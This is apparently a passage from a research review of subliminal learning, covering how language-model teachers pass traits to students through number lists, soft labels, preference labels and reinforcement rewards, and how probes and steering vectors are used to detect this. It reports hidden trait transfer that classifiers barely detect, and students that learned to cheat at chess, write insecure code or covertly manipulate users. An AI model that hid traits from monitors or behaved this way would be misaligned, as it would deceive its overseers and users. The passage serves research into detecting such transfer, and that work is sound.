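| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence tokens | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

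Accuracy on unseen science questions didn't change significantly, so the masked positions mattered far more for the trait than for the task. Both Granite students moved towards each other. In Qwen, nearly all of the reduction came from the harm-avoiding teacher's student.

The divergence tokens look harmless. They include "how" and "spread" in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, and "outcome" and "hold" in those of the harm-avoiding teacher. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in none of its occurrences in the other teacher's. Deleting a list of suspicious words would therefore remove many occurrences that are not divergence tokens along with those that are.

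A significant gap remained in both models. This may be because the definition counts only positions where the most likely token changes. Two teachers can agree on the most likely token and still give it quite different probabilities, and a student can learn from that difference over thousands of sampled answers. When reasoning is written in prose, the topics the teacher discusses may also carry the trait, and that signal would be spread over whole sentences.

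### How often each number appears

Tang and colleagues asked whether number frequencies alone could carry a preference. They took the first number from each of 10,000 replies by a biased Pythia teacher and counted how often each number occurred. They then replaced every number in the unbiased base model's replies with a random draw from those counts. The new numbers had the biased teacher's frequencies but no connection to the prompt or to each other.

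For a preference for dogs in Pythia-160M, students of the real lists gave "dog" a probability of 73.0%, students of the redrawn lists 45.9%, and control students 1.1%. The share of transfer that survived was

$$\frac{45.9 - 1.1}{73.0 - 1.1} \approx 62\%$$

Across four animals and three versions of the model, this share ranged from 40% to 92%. In four OLMo models with the elephant as the trait, it ranged from only 5% to 36%.

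Transfer of the preference to the student also depended on which numbers were common, not just on the shape of their distribution. When Tang and colleagues kept that shape but reassigned the frequencies to other numbers of the same length, transfer fell almost to the control level in five of six comparisons.

However, the Pythia figures overstate how much transfer number frequencies can produce in the usual experiment. The teachers in those experiments typically wrote one number per reply, probably because their own training had trained them to stop after naming an animal, while the redrawn lists had about ten. In the dog experiment, cutting the redrawn lists to one number reduced the share of the transfer that survived from 62% to 29%. With twelve other teachers that wrote longer replies, redrawn lists preserved only 11% of the transfer at the same stage of pretraining, though they preserved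 about half at two earlier stages.

This helps explain why older shuffling experiments had different results. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled numbers across a GPT-4.1 nano teacher's replies, which keeps their overall frequencies, transfer dropped sharply. Schrodi and colleagues found the same in Qwen and Gemma. In those models, most of the signal seems to depend on the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

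Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple logistic regression to distinguish the panda teacher's lists from control lists. Its AUC was only 0.53, meaning that it scored a random panda list above a random control list about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the preference for pandas still passed to students.

A student has the advantage of learning from all the lists together. If the classifier's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.53 means that their averages are about a tenth of a standard deviation apart. That difference is too small to be useful for judging one list, but over 10,000 lists of each kind it would be more than seven standard errors, assuming that the 0.53 isn't due to chance. The student may also respond to patterns that a logistic regression can't represent.

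Van der Weijden and colleagues found that transfer of the preference grew stronger as they shortened the numbers in the lists from three digits to two and then one, for every animal except the panda. They had expected the opposite, because shorter numbers give the teacher fewer ways to encode anything. They suggest that the signal becomes more concentrated when the teacher has fewer tokens to choose from. That would fit a signal made of many small changes in probability better than one that relies on a few special numbers.

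### Taking the trait's own words out of soft labels

Tang and colleagues tested how much the teacher's probabilities for animal names contribute to on-policy distillation that uses the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. They removed 43 tokens that spell the names of ten animals before computing either model's probabilities, so the loss no longer depended directly on those names. Transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but stayed above the control level.

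The remaining effect could have come through related words that weren't on the list. Madl's experiments show how easily this can happen, since a student acquired a preference for a masked word from the probabilities of its neighbours. Removing a trait's name is therefore a good way to test how much the name contributes, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining tokens are unrelated to the trait.

### Preference labels and scores

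The teacher doesn't have to write anything, or even supply its probabilities. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, an unbiased Qwen2.5-7B student writes five number lists for each prompt, and a second copy of the model acts as judge. For each list $c$, the experimenters compute how much more likely it is when the judge's prompt mentions a love of, say, cats:

$$\Delta s(c) = \log p_{\text{judge}}(c \mid \text{cat prompt}) - \log p_{\text{judge}}(c \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

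The list with the highest value becomes the preferred reply and the list with the lowest becomes the rejected one. The student then trains with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones. A second student trains on the same pairs with the labels swapped, which is a good control because both students see identical text.

The student with the original labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the student with swapped labels on 96% of test questions for lions and 82% for cats, but only 52% for pandas, which is no better than chance. The judge's scores determine both which two of the five lists form a pair and their order. There are 20 possible ordered pairs, so the channel can carry up to 4.3 bits per pair, while the paper describes it as one bit.

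Results were much less consistent when judges stated their choice between two lists in words, as judges usually do in practice. When the judge's bias came only from its prompt, the student trained on the original labels beat the student trained on swapped labels on only 0%, 12% and 34% of questions for cats, lions and pandas, the opposite of the expected result. A judge that had learned the preference through fine-tuning did better for lions and pandas but failed for cats.

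Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to a common form of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimisation. The student writes eight lists of invented words or numbers for a prompt, and the judge's log-probability for each list is its reward $r_i$. Training compares each reward with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

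Lists with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the rest less likely. The student never sees anything the judge has written. Each experiment pairs two students that start out identical, one with a judge that loves elephants, for example, and one with a judge that loves tigers. Let $B$ be the student's log-probability for "elephant" minus that for "tiger", averaged over test questions. To a first approximation, a training step changes it by

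$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A_i k_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $k_i$ is how strongly making list $i$ more likely raises $B$.

Kim and Choi use this to divide transfer into four stages, and a trait can fail to get through at any of them. In *emission*, the judge's animal affects how it scores the lists. In *absorption*, the lists that the elephant judge favours more than the tiger judge does have a high $k_i$, so rewarding them moves the student towards elephants. In *transfer*, these shifts build up over 80 training steps. In *behaviour*, the shift in $B$ reaches the student's actual answers.

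They found significant transfer in 17 of 46 combinations of student, judge, carrier and animal pair. Even the largest effect was small, with the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differing by a factor of about 1.18 between the paired students. The animal named in sampled answers changed in two of the twelve combinations they checked, which isn't significant given the number of tests.

To confirm the cause, the researchers took two of the combinations and split the reward into a part the two judges shared and a part that differed between them. Removing the differing part eliminated transfer, although the student still changed as much overall. With a judge from another model family, the animal still affected the scores but favoured different lists, and the researchers detected no transfer. Transfer failed at the absorption stage, which gives a more specific reason why a shared base model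 usually helps.

Simple features carried the trait. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. In number lists, each animal came with a bias towards larger or smaller numbers, unrelated to the animal's real size. Most of this number bias remained when the judge was told that it *hated* the animal, so the bias comes mainly from mentioning the animal and much less from the judge's attitude to it.

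### A shallow carrier and what the student acquires

Surface features of text, such as digits, the word "how" or the size of a number, can carry a trait that isn't superficial. These features affect how training changes the student's weights, but what the student acquires depends on how the changed weights behave on other inputs. In earlier experiments, for example, students learned from number lists to cheat at chess and to answer in French after a woman's name.

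Madl uses the same kind of test to separate a word preference from a more complex behaviour, sycophancy, defined here as a tendency to agree with users' false claims. Madl left words of agreement and correction out of the loss and measured how much more agreement rose for false claims than for true ones, so a general habit of saying yes would cancel out. The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect. Masking up to a thousand further tokens that best predicted agreement or disagreement didn't remove it, whereas masking a hundred neighbours had almost eliminated the preference for a single word. The training prompts contained factual claims, so this isn't transfer through unrelated data, but a raised probability for a few words can't explain it.

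When the link that carries a trait also produces the student's answer, the result may be shallow. In the single-word experiments, Madl kept the trained student's internal layers fixed and replaced only the word's output vector. When the new vector didn't overlap with those of the word's neighbours, the word's raised probability disappeared completely. These students had probably acquired little more than a bias towards a group of related tokens. A preference that guided choices between options labelled A and B should survive this change, but Madl didn't test such choices.

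Training data whose meaning relates to the trait also doesn't establish that the student acquired a disposition. A student trained on essays praising owls might learn only to say "owl" more often.

Researchers could connect the two questions by giving behavioural tests to the students they train on altered data. Tang and colleagues scored the students they trained on redrawn numbers by the probability of the animal's name. Researchers could also ask those students which of two animals they like less, and compare their answers with those of students trained on the real lists. This would show whether number frequencies have the same effect as the full lists or only make the animal's name more likely.

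## Probes and steering vectors inside the student

Behavioural tests cover only a sample of the situations a student might face, so researchers also look inside it for what produces its answers. They can try to read the trait from the student's activations, or alter the activations and see whether the trait changes. Reading the activations is easier but reveals much less about what produces the answers.

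### What a probe can show

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers run the model on many labelled texts, save the activation vector $h$ at one layer, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

is near 1 for texts with the label and near 0 for the rest. The model itself doesn't change. If the probe also labels new texts correctly, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

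The model may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites Ravichander and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that probes can accurately read properties a model doesn't need for its task. It is especially easy to probe for the wrong thing in distilled students. The reference model already represents owls, so a probe that detects talk of owls should work equally well in the owl student, the control student and the reference model. A probe trained to distinguish the owl student's activations from the control student's would probably succeed too, because any two sets of weights produce slightly different activations. Neither result would be evidence of a preference. A better target is how highly the model rates an option, which Gilg and colleagues read from Gemma's activations.

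A probe can also score well because of what the probe itself has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave each word a random label, so that "owl" might always be a 3 and "tree" always a 1, and trained a second probe to predict these labels. The model never learned the random labels, so the second probe's success measures how much a probe can simply memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends the resulting measure:

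$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels}$$

If one probe scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on random ones, its selectivity is 5 points. A simpler probe that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points, so it is much better evidence even though it is slightly less accurate.

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected to a control that gives each word a fixed random label. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but its random label never changes. The best control probe therefore only memorises each word's label, which is a different kind of task from the real one.

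More recent controls stay closer to the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will succeed at a task from activations at different points in its written reasoning. One control shuffles the success labels among activations from the same point, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can beat chance only by learning how often each point leads to success. All 50 real probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen.

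*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows how a probe's accuracy can mislead without a control. In all six models tested, a probe for object colour ranked the right answer in its top ten at least 82% of the time. The control probes did as well or better, which isn't surprising with only about eight colours to choose from.

The most relevant control for distillation may be one from *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on benchmark questions. It compares each probe with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of texts. Researchers should probe an owl student and a control student on the same texts, because otherwise the probe might only be detecting how the texts differ. *Excess Separability* also warns that a failed probe is weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that the information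 isn't linearly readable at the place probed.

### Removing a direction

To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers often delete the probe's direction from the activations and measure how much the model's performance drops. With $\hat w$ as the direction scaled to length one, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (h^\top \hat w)\,\hat w$$

Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* that deleting what a probe reads usually leaves the information in place. For example, a model might store a value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, with the probe reading the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second. The model's performance collapses if its later layers use the first copy and stays the same if they use the second, although the information is still there in both cases.

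Jiang found the same pattern in small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang deleted one direction, newly fitted probes were as accurate as the original ones in every case checked. Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear probe could beat chance. In two pretrained models, removing all of these directions lowered the model's accuracy by 71% and 89% of its original level, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 3%. Deleting the first direction alone had lowered accuracy by only 0.02% in one of these models.

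If deleting a single direction only slightly reduces the student's trait-related behaviour, the student may still be using the trait. A large reduction shows that the behaviour depends on that direction, but the trait may also be stored elsewhere.

### The teacher vector and the student vector

Blank and colleagues went beyond probing by measuring what the trait prompt does to the teacher and what training does to the student, then checking whether the two changes match. Let $h_{\text{ref}}$ and $h_{\text{stu}}$ be the activations of the reference model and the student, $x$ a request for numbers, $s_{\text{trait}}$ a system prompt such as "You love cats", and $s_0$ a neutral system prompt. The teacher vector is the average effect of the trait prompt on the reference model:

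$$v_T = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_{\text{ref}}(s_0, x)\big]$$

The student vector is the average effect of training, with the neutral prompt in both models:

$$v_S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{stu}}(s_0, x) - h_{\text{ref}}(s_0, x)\big]$$

The teacher vector captures how a love of cats changes the model's activations just before it writes a list of numbers. Neither formula involves a question about animals.

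To follow the student during training, they computed its average shift $\Delta h_n$ after $n$ steps and compared it with the teacher vector, averaging over layers:

$$\mathrm{EAS}_n = \cos(v_T, \Delta h_n)$$

Empirical activation similarity (EAS) rose steadily over the first 1,000 steps for every trait, but stayed near 0.1 for control students, which were trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. Two random vectors with a few thousand dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even the control students moved slightly in the teacher vector's direction. One likely reason is that the teacher vectors for different traits overlap, since all come from number prompts. When the part common to all traits was subtracted, each student vector still matched its own teacher's vector, and its similarity to the other teachers' vectors was typically near zero.

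Similarity doesn't establish cause, so Blank and colleagues also added or removed each vector:

| Intervention | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the teacher vector to the reference model, without the trait prompt | While it writes the training numbers | Students trained on the numbers acquire the trait |
| Remove the teacher vector from the prompted teacher | While it writes the training numbers | Students acquire almost none of the trait |
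| Add the student vector to the reference model | While it answers the test questions | The model expresses the trait much more often |
| Undo the student's change along the student vector | While it answers the test questions | Over half of the trait-aligned behaviour disappears |

The last intervention replaces the student's activation along the vector with the reference model's value. If the reference model has a value of 1 along the vector and the student has 5, the student's value becomes 1 and its values in all other directions stay the same. Setting the value to zero instead could produce activations unlike any the model normally has. The intervention tests how much of the student's new behaviour depends on the change that training made along this one direction, which is a narrower question than Jiang's.

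The pattern held for several LoRA settings and when the carrier was computer code or paraphrased text. It also held for a teacher fine-tuned on 400 questions and answers about loving cats, whose student named the cat 19.2% of the time. Adding the student vector to the reference model reproduced 58% of that preference, and undoing the change in the student removed over 80% of it.

The layer and strength of the added vector differed between these experiments. In Qwen, for example, the student vector came from layer 10 and was added at every layer at 0.6 times its length, while the teacher vector came from layer 23 and was added there at three times its length. Searching over settings is a fair way to test whether some version of the vector is enough. But the comparison vectors, including random ones and those for other animals, should get the same search, because some setting might make almost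 any vector look effective.

The vector also leaves part of the effect unexplained. Adding the teacher vector at half strength improved the reference model's predictions of the cat teacher's numbers by 0.045 nats per token, about 32% of the improvement from the full cat prompt. In Qwen, adding the student vector didn't fully reproduce the student's liking for cats, and undoing it didn't fully remove that liking. The abstract on the conference page describes subliminal learning as ["mediated by a single steering vector"]. Another version has "primarily mediated", which fits these results better.

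The same vectors may help explain why traits rarely pass between different models. Adding a trait's vector to a model usually improved its predictions of numbers written by the same model with that trait. When OLMo predicted Qwen's numbers, adding OLMo's own vector made its predictions worse. A student from another family would therefore not fit the training data any better by moving towards its own version of the trait.

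### Steered and prompted teachers

The best evidence that students can learn a vector comes from experiments in which the teacher's trait is itself a vector, so researchers know what to look for. Morgulis and Hewitt found that their students' activations shifted in the direction of the teacher's vector. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher instead of adding it, the students generally shifted the opposite way. When they steered the teacher from a later layer onwards, the largest shift in the student also moved to later layers. They recovered a similar vector from the number lists by freezing the reference model and training a single vector to predict the lists.

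Prompted teachers may transmit a preference differently from steered ones. Hadley and Gultepe trained students of both kinds of teacher in Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A student of a cat-steered teacher shifted strongly towards the cat vector, with a peak at the layer where the teacher had been steered. A student of a cat-prompted teacher showed no such peak, although it had acquired at least as strong a preference for cats. Hadley and Gultepe also froze the reference model and trained a single vector on the number lists, as Morgulis and Hewitt did. Vectors trained on a steered teacher's lists produced the preference even more strongly than ordinary LoRA training did, but those trained on a prompted teacher's lists produced no reliable preference.

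This seems to contradict Blank and colleagues, whose main experiments used prompted teachers. The choice of vector could explain part of the disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe's cat vector is the activation for "Tell me about cats" minus the average for 55 animals, so it represents cats as a topic. Blank and colleagues' teacher vector captures how a prompt about loving cats affects a model that is writing numbers. A student could match the teacher vector without matching the cat vector.

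That doesn't explain why training a vector directly on the prompted teacher's lists failed, since this test doesn't depend on which cat vector is chosen. But Hadley and Gultepe trained the vector at only one layer, and a system prompt changes activations at every layer. Blank and colleagues often applied their vectors at all layers, and mostly studied other models. The next step is to compute their teacher vector for Hadley and Gultepe's students. If it doesn't match those students' shifts either, some students acquire an animal preference without learning anything close to a single vector.

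### Vectors without a trait

A student can also learn a vector that has no recognisable meaning. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors and had them write number lists. Within 1,000 training steps, the students' shifts reached a cosine above 0.5 with the random vectors, much as they did when the teachers were steered with meaningful vectors. The students also predicted the steered teachers' lists better than the reference model did, even though the random vectors gave them no trait to show.

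Two vectors meant to produce baby talk and Gen-Z slang gave a similar result. The steered teachers showed these styles less than 20% of the time, and their students learned the vectors but not the styles. By contrast, vectors for happiness or talking like a pirate changed the teachers' ordinary answers, and their students' answers changed too.

A close match between the student's and the teacher's activations isn't enough to show that the student has acquired a disposition. It shows that training copied the change made to the teacher, but a behavioural test is still needed to find out what that change does. Even at a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of the squared length of the student's shift lies along the teacher's vector, so the rest of the shift could matter too.

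The measure is more useful for interpreting a null result. If a student doesn't name the teacher's animal and its activations haven't moved towards the teacher vector, the student probably didn't pick up the training signal. If they have moved, it did pick up the signal, but either the vector has little effect on the answers or something else in the student masks its effect.

### Whether steerability predicts transfer

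If students acquire traits by learning a vector, traits should transfer best when steering with that vector produces them effectively. Blank and colleagues compared 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B and found a rank correlation of 0.752 between how often the steered model named each animal and how often the student did. With so few animals, a rough 95% interval is 0.4 to 0.9. The researchers found a similar relationship in Llama and OLMo.

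Tang and colleagues tested the idea within a single trait. They fine-tuned 102 teachers from Pythia-160M to prefer dogs, using different training settings, and trained a student on each teacher's numbers. They also measured each teacher's steerability, which is how much its vector raised the probability of "dog" in the untrained model. Steerability had a rank correlation of 0.80 with transfer. The correlation was slightly higher for the teacher's preference for dogs, at 0.86, and that preference takes much less work to measure.

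Steerability correlated with the students' ranks, but after controlling for the teacher's preference, the remaining correlation was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. Teacher preference explained 73.8% of the variance in the ranks, and adding steerability explained another 0.3 percentage points.

This weakens the case that steerability predicts transfer, but it is a poor test of whether a vector causes transfer. Fine-tuning might give a teacher its preference for dogs by adding something close to a vector. The teacher's preference and its steerability would then both measure the same change, so holding one fixed would remove the other's correlation with transfer even if the vector caused all of the transfer.

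The measurements also hit a ceiling. Sixty of the teachers gave "dog" a probability above 99%, and for 53 of these, steering was within 5% of the largest possible effect. Their students ranged from 4% to 97%, so small differences near the ceiling could matter a lot but be hard to measure. The strongest correlation with transfer, −0.88, was for the average length of the teacher's number lists, which probably reflects how fine-tuning taught the teachers to stop early. This suggests that a measure can correlate strongly with transfer without revealing the mechanism.

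Blank and colleagues compared different animals, whereas Tang and colleagues compared teachers that all preferred dogs. A Qwen teacher told to love frogs presumably names frogs about as reliably as one told to love cats names cats, yet no student learned to prefer frogs. If so, the teacher's preference can't explain why the students' results differed between the two animals, but steerability might. Reporting each prompted teacher's score alongside its student's would settle this.

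### What one vector doesn't reproduce

Blank and colleagues don't claim to fully explain subliminal learning. They repeated the toy digit experiment but let the student change only its biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, and its accuracy stayed near chance. Adding constants wasn't enough to learn this skill, so the vector account doesn't cover it.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar limit in a large language model. To test whether a vector could predict the small random network as well as their student did, they fitted one directly to 48,000 examples of the task. They tried every layer, then added the vector at just one, and only at the last token of the prompt. They tested the vector and the student on inputs written in unfamiliar ways. The scores are the share of variance explained ($R^2$), and a negative score is worse than always giving the average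 answer.

| Inputs | Straight-line formula | Fitted vector | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| The same numbers plus one half | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Whole numbers written as words | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

On familiar inputs, the vector and the student scored equally well. When every number was increased by one half, the student kept about three quarters of its score, as the teacher did, while the vector kept just over a quarter. This suggests the student's method is closer to the teacher's than the vector is, even though the vector was fitted to the task and the student was trained without any examples of it.

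A vector fitted to letter counting reached 48.8% accuracy, which falls between the two students' 44.1% and 59.8%.

No system prompt tested reproduced the random network either. The student's mean error was 3.73, compared with 5.46 for always giving the average answer. A prompt that described the network's architecture gave an error of 12.30. Adding worked examples to a prompt helped, but even with 128 of them the error was 5.59, slightly worse than always giving the average.

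These results rule out a strong version of the single-vector account, in which one constant vector at one layer could replace anything a student learns this way. They don't rule out several vectors at different layers, or one vector that acts on every token of the prompt, as Blank and colleagues' did. The vector comparison for the random network also covers only one of the three networks, the one whose function transferred best.

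These results are even weaker evidence against the vector account of animal preferences. The random network was new to the model, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it well. To name a favourite animal, a student only has to favour one familiar answer over another, and a vector can plausibly produce that preference. Dubiński and colleagues accept that learning a vector may explain some transfer. In their chess experiment, the teacher's cheating came from a single added vector. The untrained model could already cheat at chess but couldn't compute the random function. Whether a vector is enough probably depends more on what the model can already do than on how complicated the behaviour looks.

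### Drift along a trait direction

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* describes a similar process using the probabilities of whole replies instead of activations. For a prompt $p$ and reply $r$, it defines a preference gap, which measures how much more likely the reply is under the trait prompt than under $K$ neutral prompts:

$$G(p,r) = \log P(r \mid s_{\text{trait}}, p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(r \mid s_k, p)$$

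Averaged over replies from the biased teacher, this gap equals an average of KL divergences, so it can't be negative. The gap can be positive or negative for a single list, but on average the teacher's lists favour the trait prompt.

The student's position along the trait direction comes from the log-probabilities it gives to a fixed set of answers. With these collected in a vector $\ell_\theta$ and combined using fixed weights $w$, the drift from the reference model's weights $\theta_0$ is

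$$\widehat{\delta c}(\theta) = w^\top(\ell_\theta - \ell_{\theta_0})$$

The preference gap of a single list only weakly predicted how far training on it moved the student, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. Sorting the lists into ten groups by gap and training a student on each group for 200 steps gave correlations between 0.77 and 0.85 between a group's average gap and its student's drift. A small effect that accumulates over many steps would produce this pattern. But group averages are less noisy than single lists and tend to correlate more strongly anyway, so the contrast probably exaggerates how much the effect accumulates.

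The intervention is better evidence. It adds a penalty to the loss whenever the drift leaves a narrow range around zero:

| Model and trait | Before training | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen, whale | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama, owl | 1.0% | 17.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen, malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |

The Qwen students predicted the number lists almost as accurately as before, but the Llama students in the animal experiments lost about four percentage points of accuracy. The penalty held the average drift at zero, but 6.4% of answers were still malicious, so some of the trait may have transferred along a direction that the fixed answers didn't measure.

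It is less clear what kind of trait the penalty blocks. If the fixed answers include statements of the preference, holding their probabilities steady is close to training the student not to express it. That would suppress a word bias as easily as a real preference. Adding reversed questions to the fixed set would help tell the two apart.

Drift also did not reliably predict behaviour. Llama students of whale-loving teachers drifted by 4.3 units, more than Qwen students of cat-loving teachers did, yet named the whale only 0.6% of the time. In an experiment that replaced part of the training data after each pass, Gemma students of a tiger-loving teacher drifted less but named tigers slightly more often.

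### Whether one vector can amount to a preference

If a student's liking for owls comes almost entirely from one vector added to its activations on every prompt, someone could argue that this is only a general shift and that the student has no preference.

This wouldn't follow for Schwitzgebel, for whom the pattern of choices is what counts, because a constant cause can have very selective effects. A hunger hormone rises throughout a person's bloodstream, but the person chooses food when it is on offer and otherwise carries on with other things. An added vector can be just as selective. One made a teacher switch to French only after female names, so another could make a student favour owls only when a choice affects owls.

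The case against is that the same vector is present whether or not owls are relevant. Millière and Buckner's conditions require a representation to carry information about the thing it represents, and a shift that is identical on every prompt can't carry information about whether the current choice would help or harm owls. It may only make the topic of owls more prominent, as overly strong steering did when the model named the animal even as its least favourite.

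The second argument is right about the vector itself, but the preference could still lie in the vector's effect on later layers. A representationalist should look there for a state that encodes ratings of options, like the direction that Gilg and colleagues found, and check whether the student gives higher ratings than the control student to options that help owls and lower ratings to options that harm them. If both ratings are higher, the vector has made owls more prominent without making the student favour them.

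An easier test would compare prompts. Researchers could build one vector from "You love owls" and another from "You hate owls", both measured on number requests. Their common part mostly reflects the topic, and their difference reflects the attitude. If the student's shift lies only along the common part, calling it a love of owls would be a mistake. Kim and Choi's judges give some reason to expect a large common part, because most of their bias towards certain numbers remained when the prompt said they hated the animal. A shift that also lies along the difference would be better evidence of a preference. Researchers could then add only that part to the reference model and see whether it changes which option the model picks when the labels are just A and B.

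## Out-of-context reasoning and self-report

Fine-tuned language models can sometimes draw conclusions from their training data and use them at test time, even when the prompt doesn't mention them. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. A student that only copies its teacher's outputs shouldn't be able to do this. A distilled student that did it with its teacher's trait, for example by correctly describing a tendency that no training example described, would have done more than match word statistics.

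Most of the evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning on data that researchers wrote or computed, and it applies to distilled students only by analogy. Only two of the experiments below involve distillation. In one, a model prompted to be evil wrote number lists for another model to learn from. In the other, researchers recovered teachers' prompts from their number lists. The analogy is weakest for number lists because a human reader can't learn anything about owls from the numbers written by a teacher model that likes owls, whereas a geographer could learn something about Paris from a table of distances to it.

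### Conclusions that no training example states

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven made-up chatbots. One of them, Pangolin, answers every question in German, but the data included no examples of its answers. The test prompt asked, in English, how Pangolin would reply to a question, and the model passed if it answered in German.

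After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the model scored at most 6% across the seven chatbots, compared with 2% before training. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. Training on 300 paraphrases of each description raised the score to 17%. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two training documents, and the best model scored 9%. Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions, but they were much worse at acting on them. A model's ability to state how it should behave is therefore poor evidence that it behaves that way.

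Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models could go from examples to descriptions instead. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with code names, such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't just pick a close neighbour. The models gave the right answer 56% of the time when asked which city a code name stood for. They also gave an average probability of 57% to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, although the training data never mentioned food. Other models learned 19 simple arithmetic functions from pairs of inputs and outputs. They could often write down a function's definition or work backwards from output to input, though they failed on some of the more complex functions.

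A model that had merely become more likely to say "Paris" would say it about every code name. Treutlein and colleagues checked for this by also asking the models about other code names, and the models gave the answer more often for the correct one. A similar check for an owl student would be to ask it for the favourite animal of other people or characters.

Their coin task is closer to subliminal learning, because the evidence is statistical. Each training example showed a single flip of a coin that landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models often failed to give the right figure, but those trained on the 80% coin gave "0.8" a higher probability, which was enough to identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models. Fine-tuning can therefore combine many weak hints in a way that affects a model's answers about their source.

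### Models that describe what they learned to do

The best-known result on self-report comes from *Tell me about yourself* (2025), in which models learned to always choose the risky option or always choose the safe one across many scenarios. Nothing in the training data labelled either option as risky, as Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking or cautious, in line with their training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model, asked about its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, answers "Risk-seeking".

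*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of the original experiments with open-weight models. The last two columns show how often the models described their training correctly.

| What the model learned to do | Example question | Rank-1 adapter on one layer | Higher-rank adapters on all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
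| Prefer a gamble to a smaller, certain reward | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% | 100% |
| Write insecure code | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 85% | 82% |
| Get the user to say "ring" | Which word do you want the user to say? | 66% | 72% |
| Get the user to say "spring" | Which word do you want the user to say? | 56% | 68% |

Of these, the word game is the closest to a goal. The model has to steer a conversation so that the other person says a particular word, such as "ring", without saying it first or revealing the aim. Some of the questions call only for a definition of the word or a situation in which it would come up, so being more likely to say "ring" wouldn't be enough to answer them.

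The best control for the risk result is reversing the choices in the training data, which produces opposite self-descriptions even though the format is the same. The replication has a weaker control, because Bozoukov and colleagues don't report how often the untrained models gave the "right" answers. The nearest substitute is a test in which they added a steering vector learned on risky choices to a model and asked it about its code, or added a vector learned on code and asked about risk. Those models gave the answers that would count as self-aware 10–22% of the time.

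### One vector for the choices and the self-description

Wang and colleagues examined what fine-tuning had changed inside such models. They trained Gemma 3 12B with a rank-64 LoRA adapter on a single layer, then recorded what the adapter added to the activations at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage. Nearly every pair of these additions had a cosine close to 1 or −1, so the adapter mostly used one direction even though its rank allowed 64.

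Because this measure ignores sign, the adapter might still have pushed one way on some tokens and the opposite way on others, so Wang and colleagues tested whether a fixed vector could replace it. On the function task, vectors extracted from the adapter matched it when applied in early layers, though their results varied more and generalised less well. Vectors trained from scratch, with the rest of the model frozen, did better, matching or beating the adapters on the risk, city and function tasks when tested with questions unlike any in the training data.

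The proposed explanation is that the model already represents a concept such as risk and uses it in many tasks. Pushing the activations towards that concept improves the model's predictions of risky choices and also changes how it describes itself. This general shift needs no separate process by which the model examines its own behaviour. The vector from the cautious model fits this explanation, since the tokens it promoted most included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages. But the vector for Tokyo promoted tokens with no apparent connection to the city.

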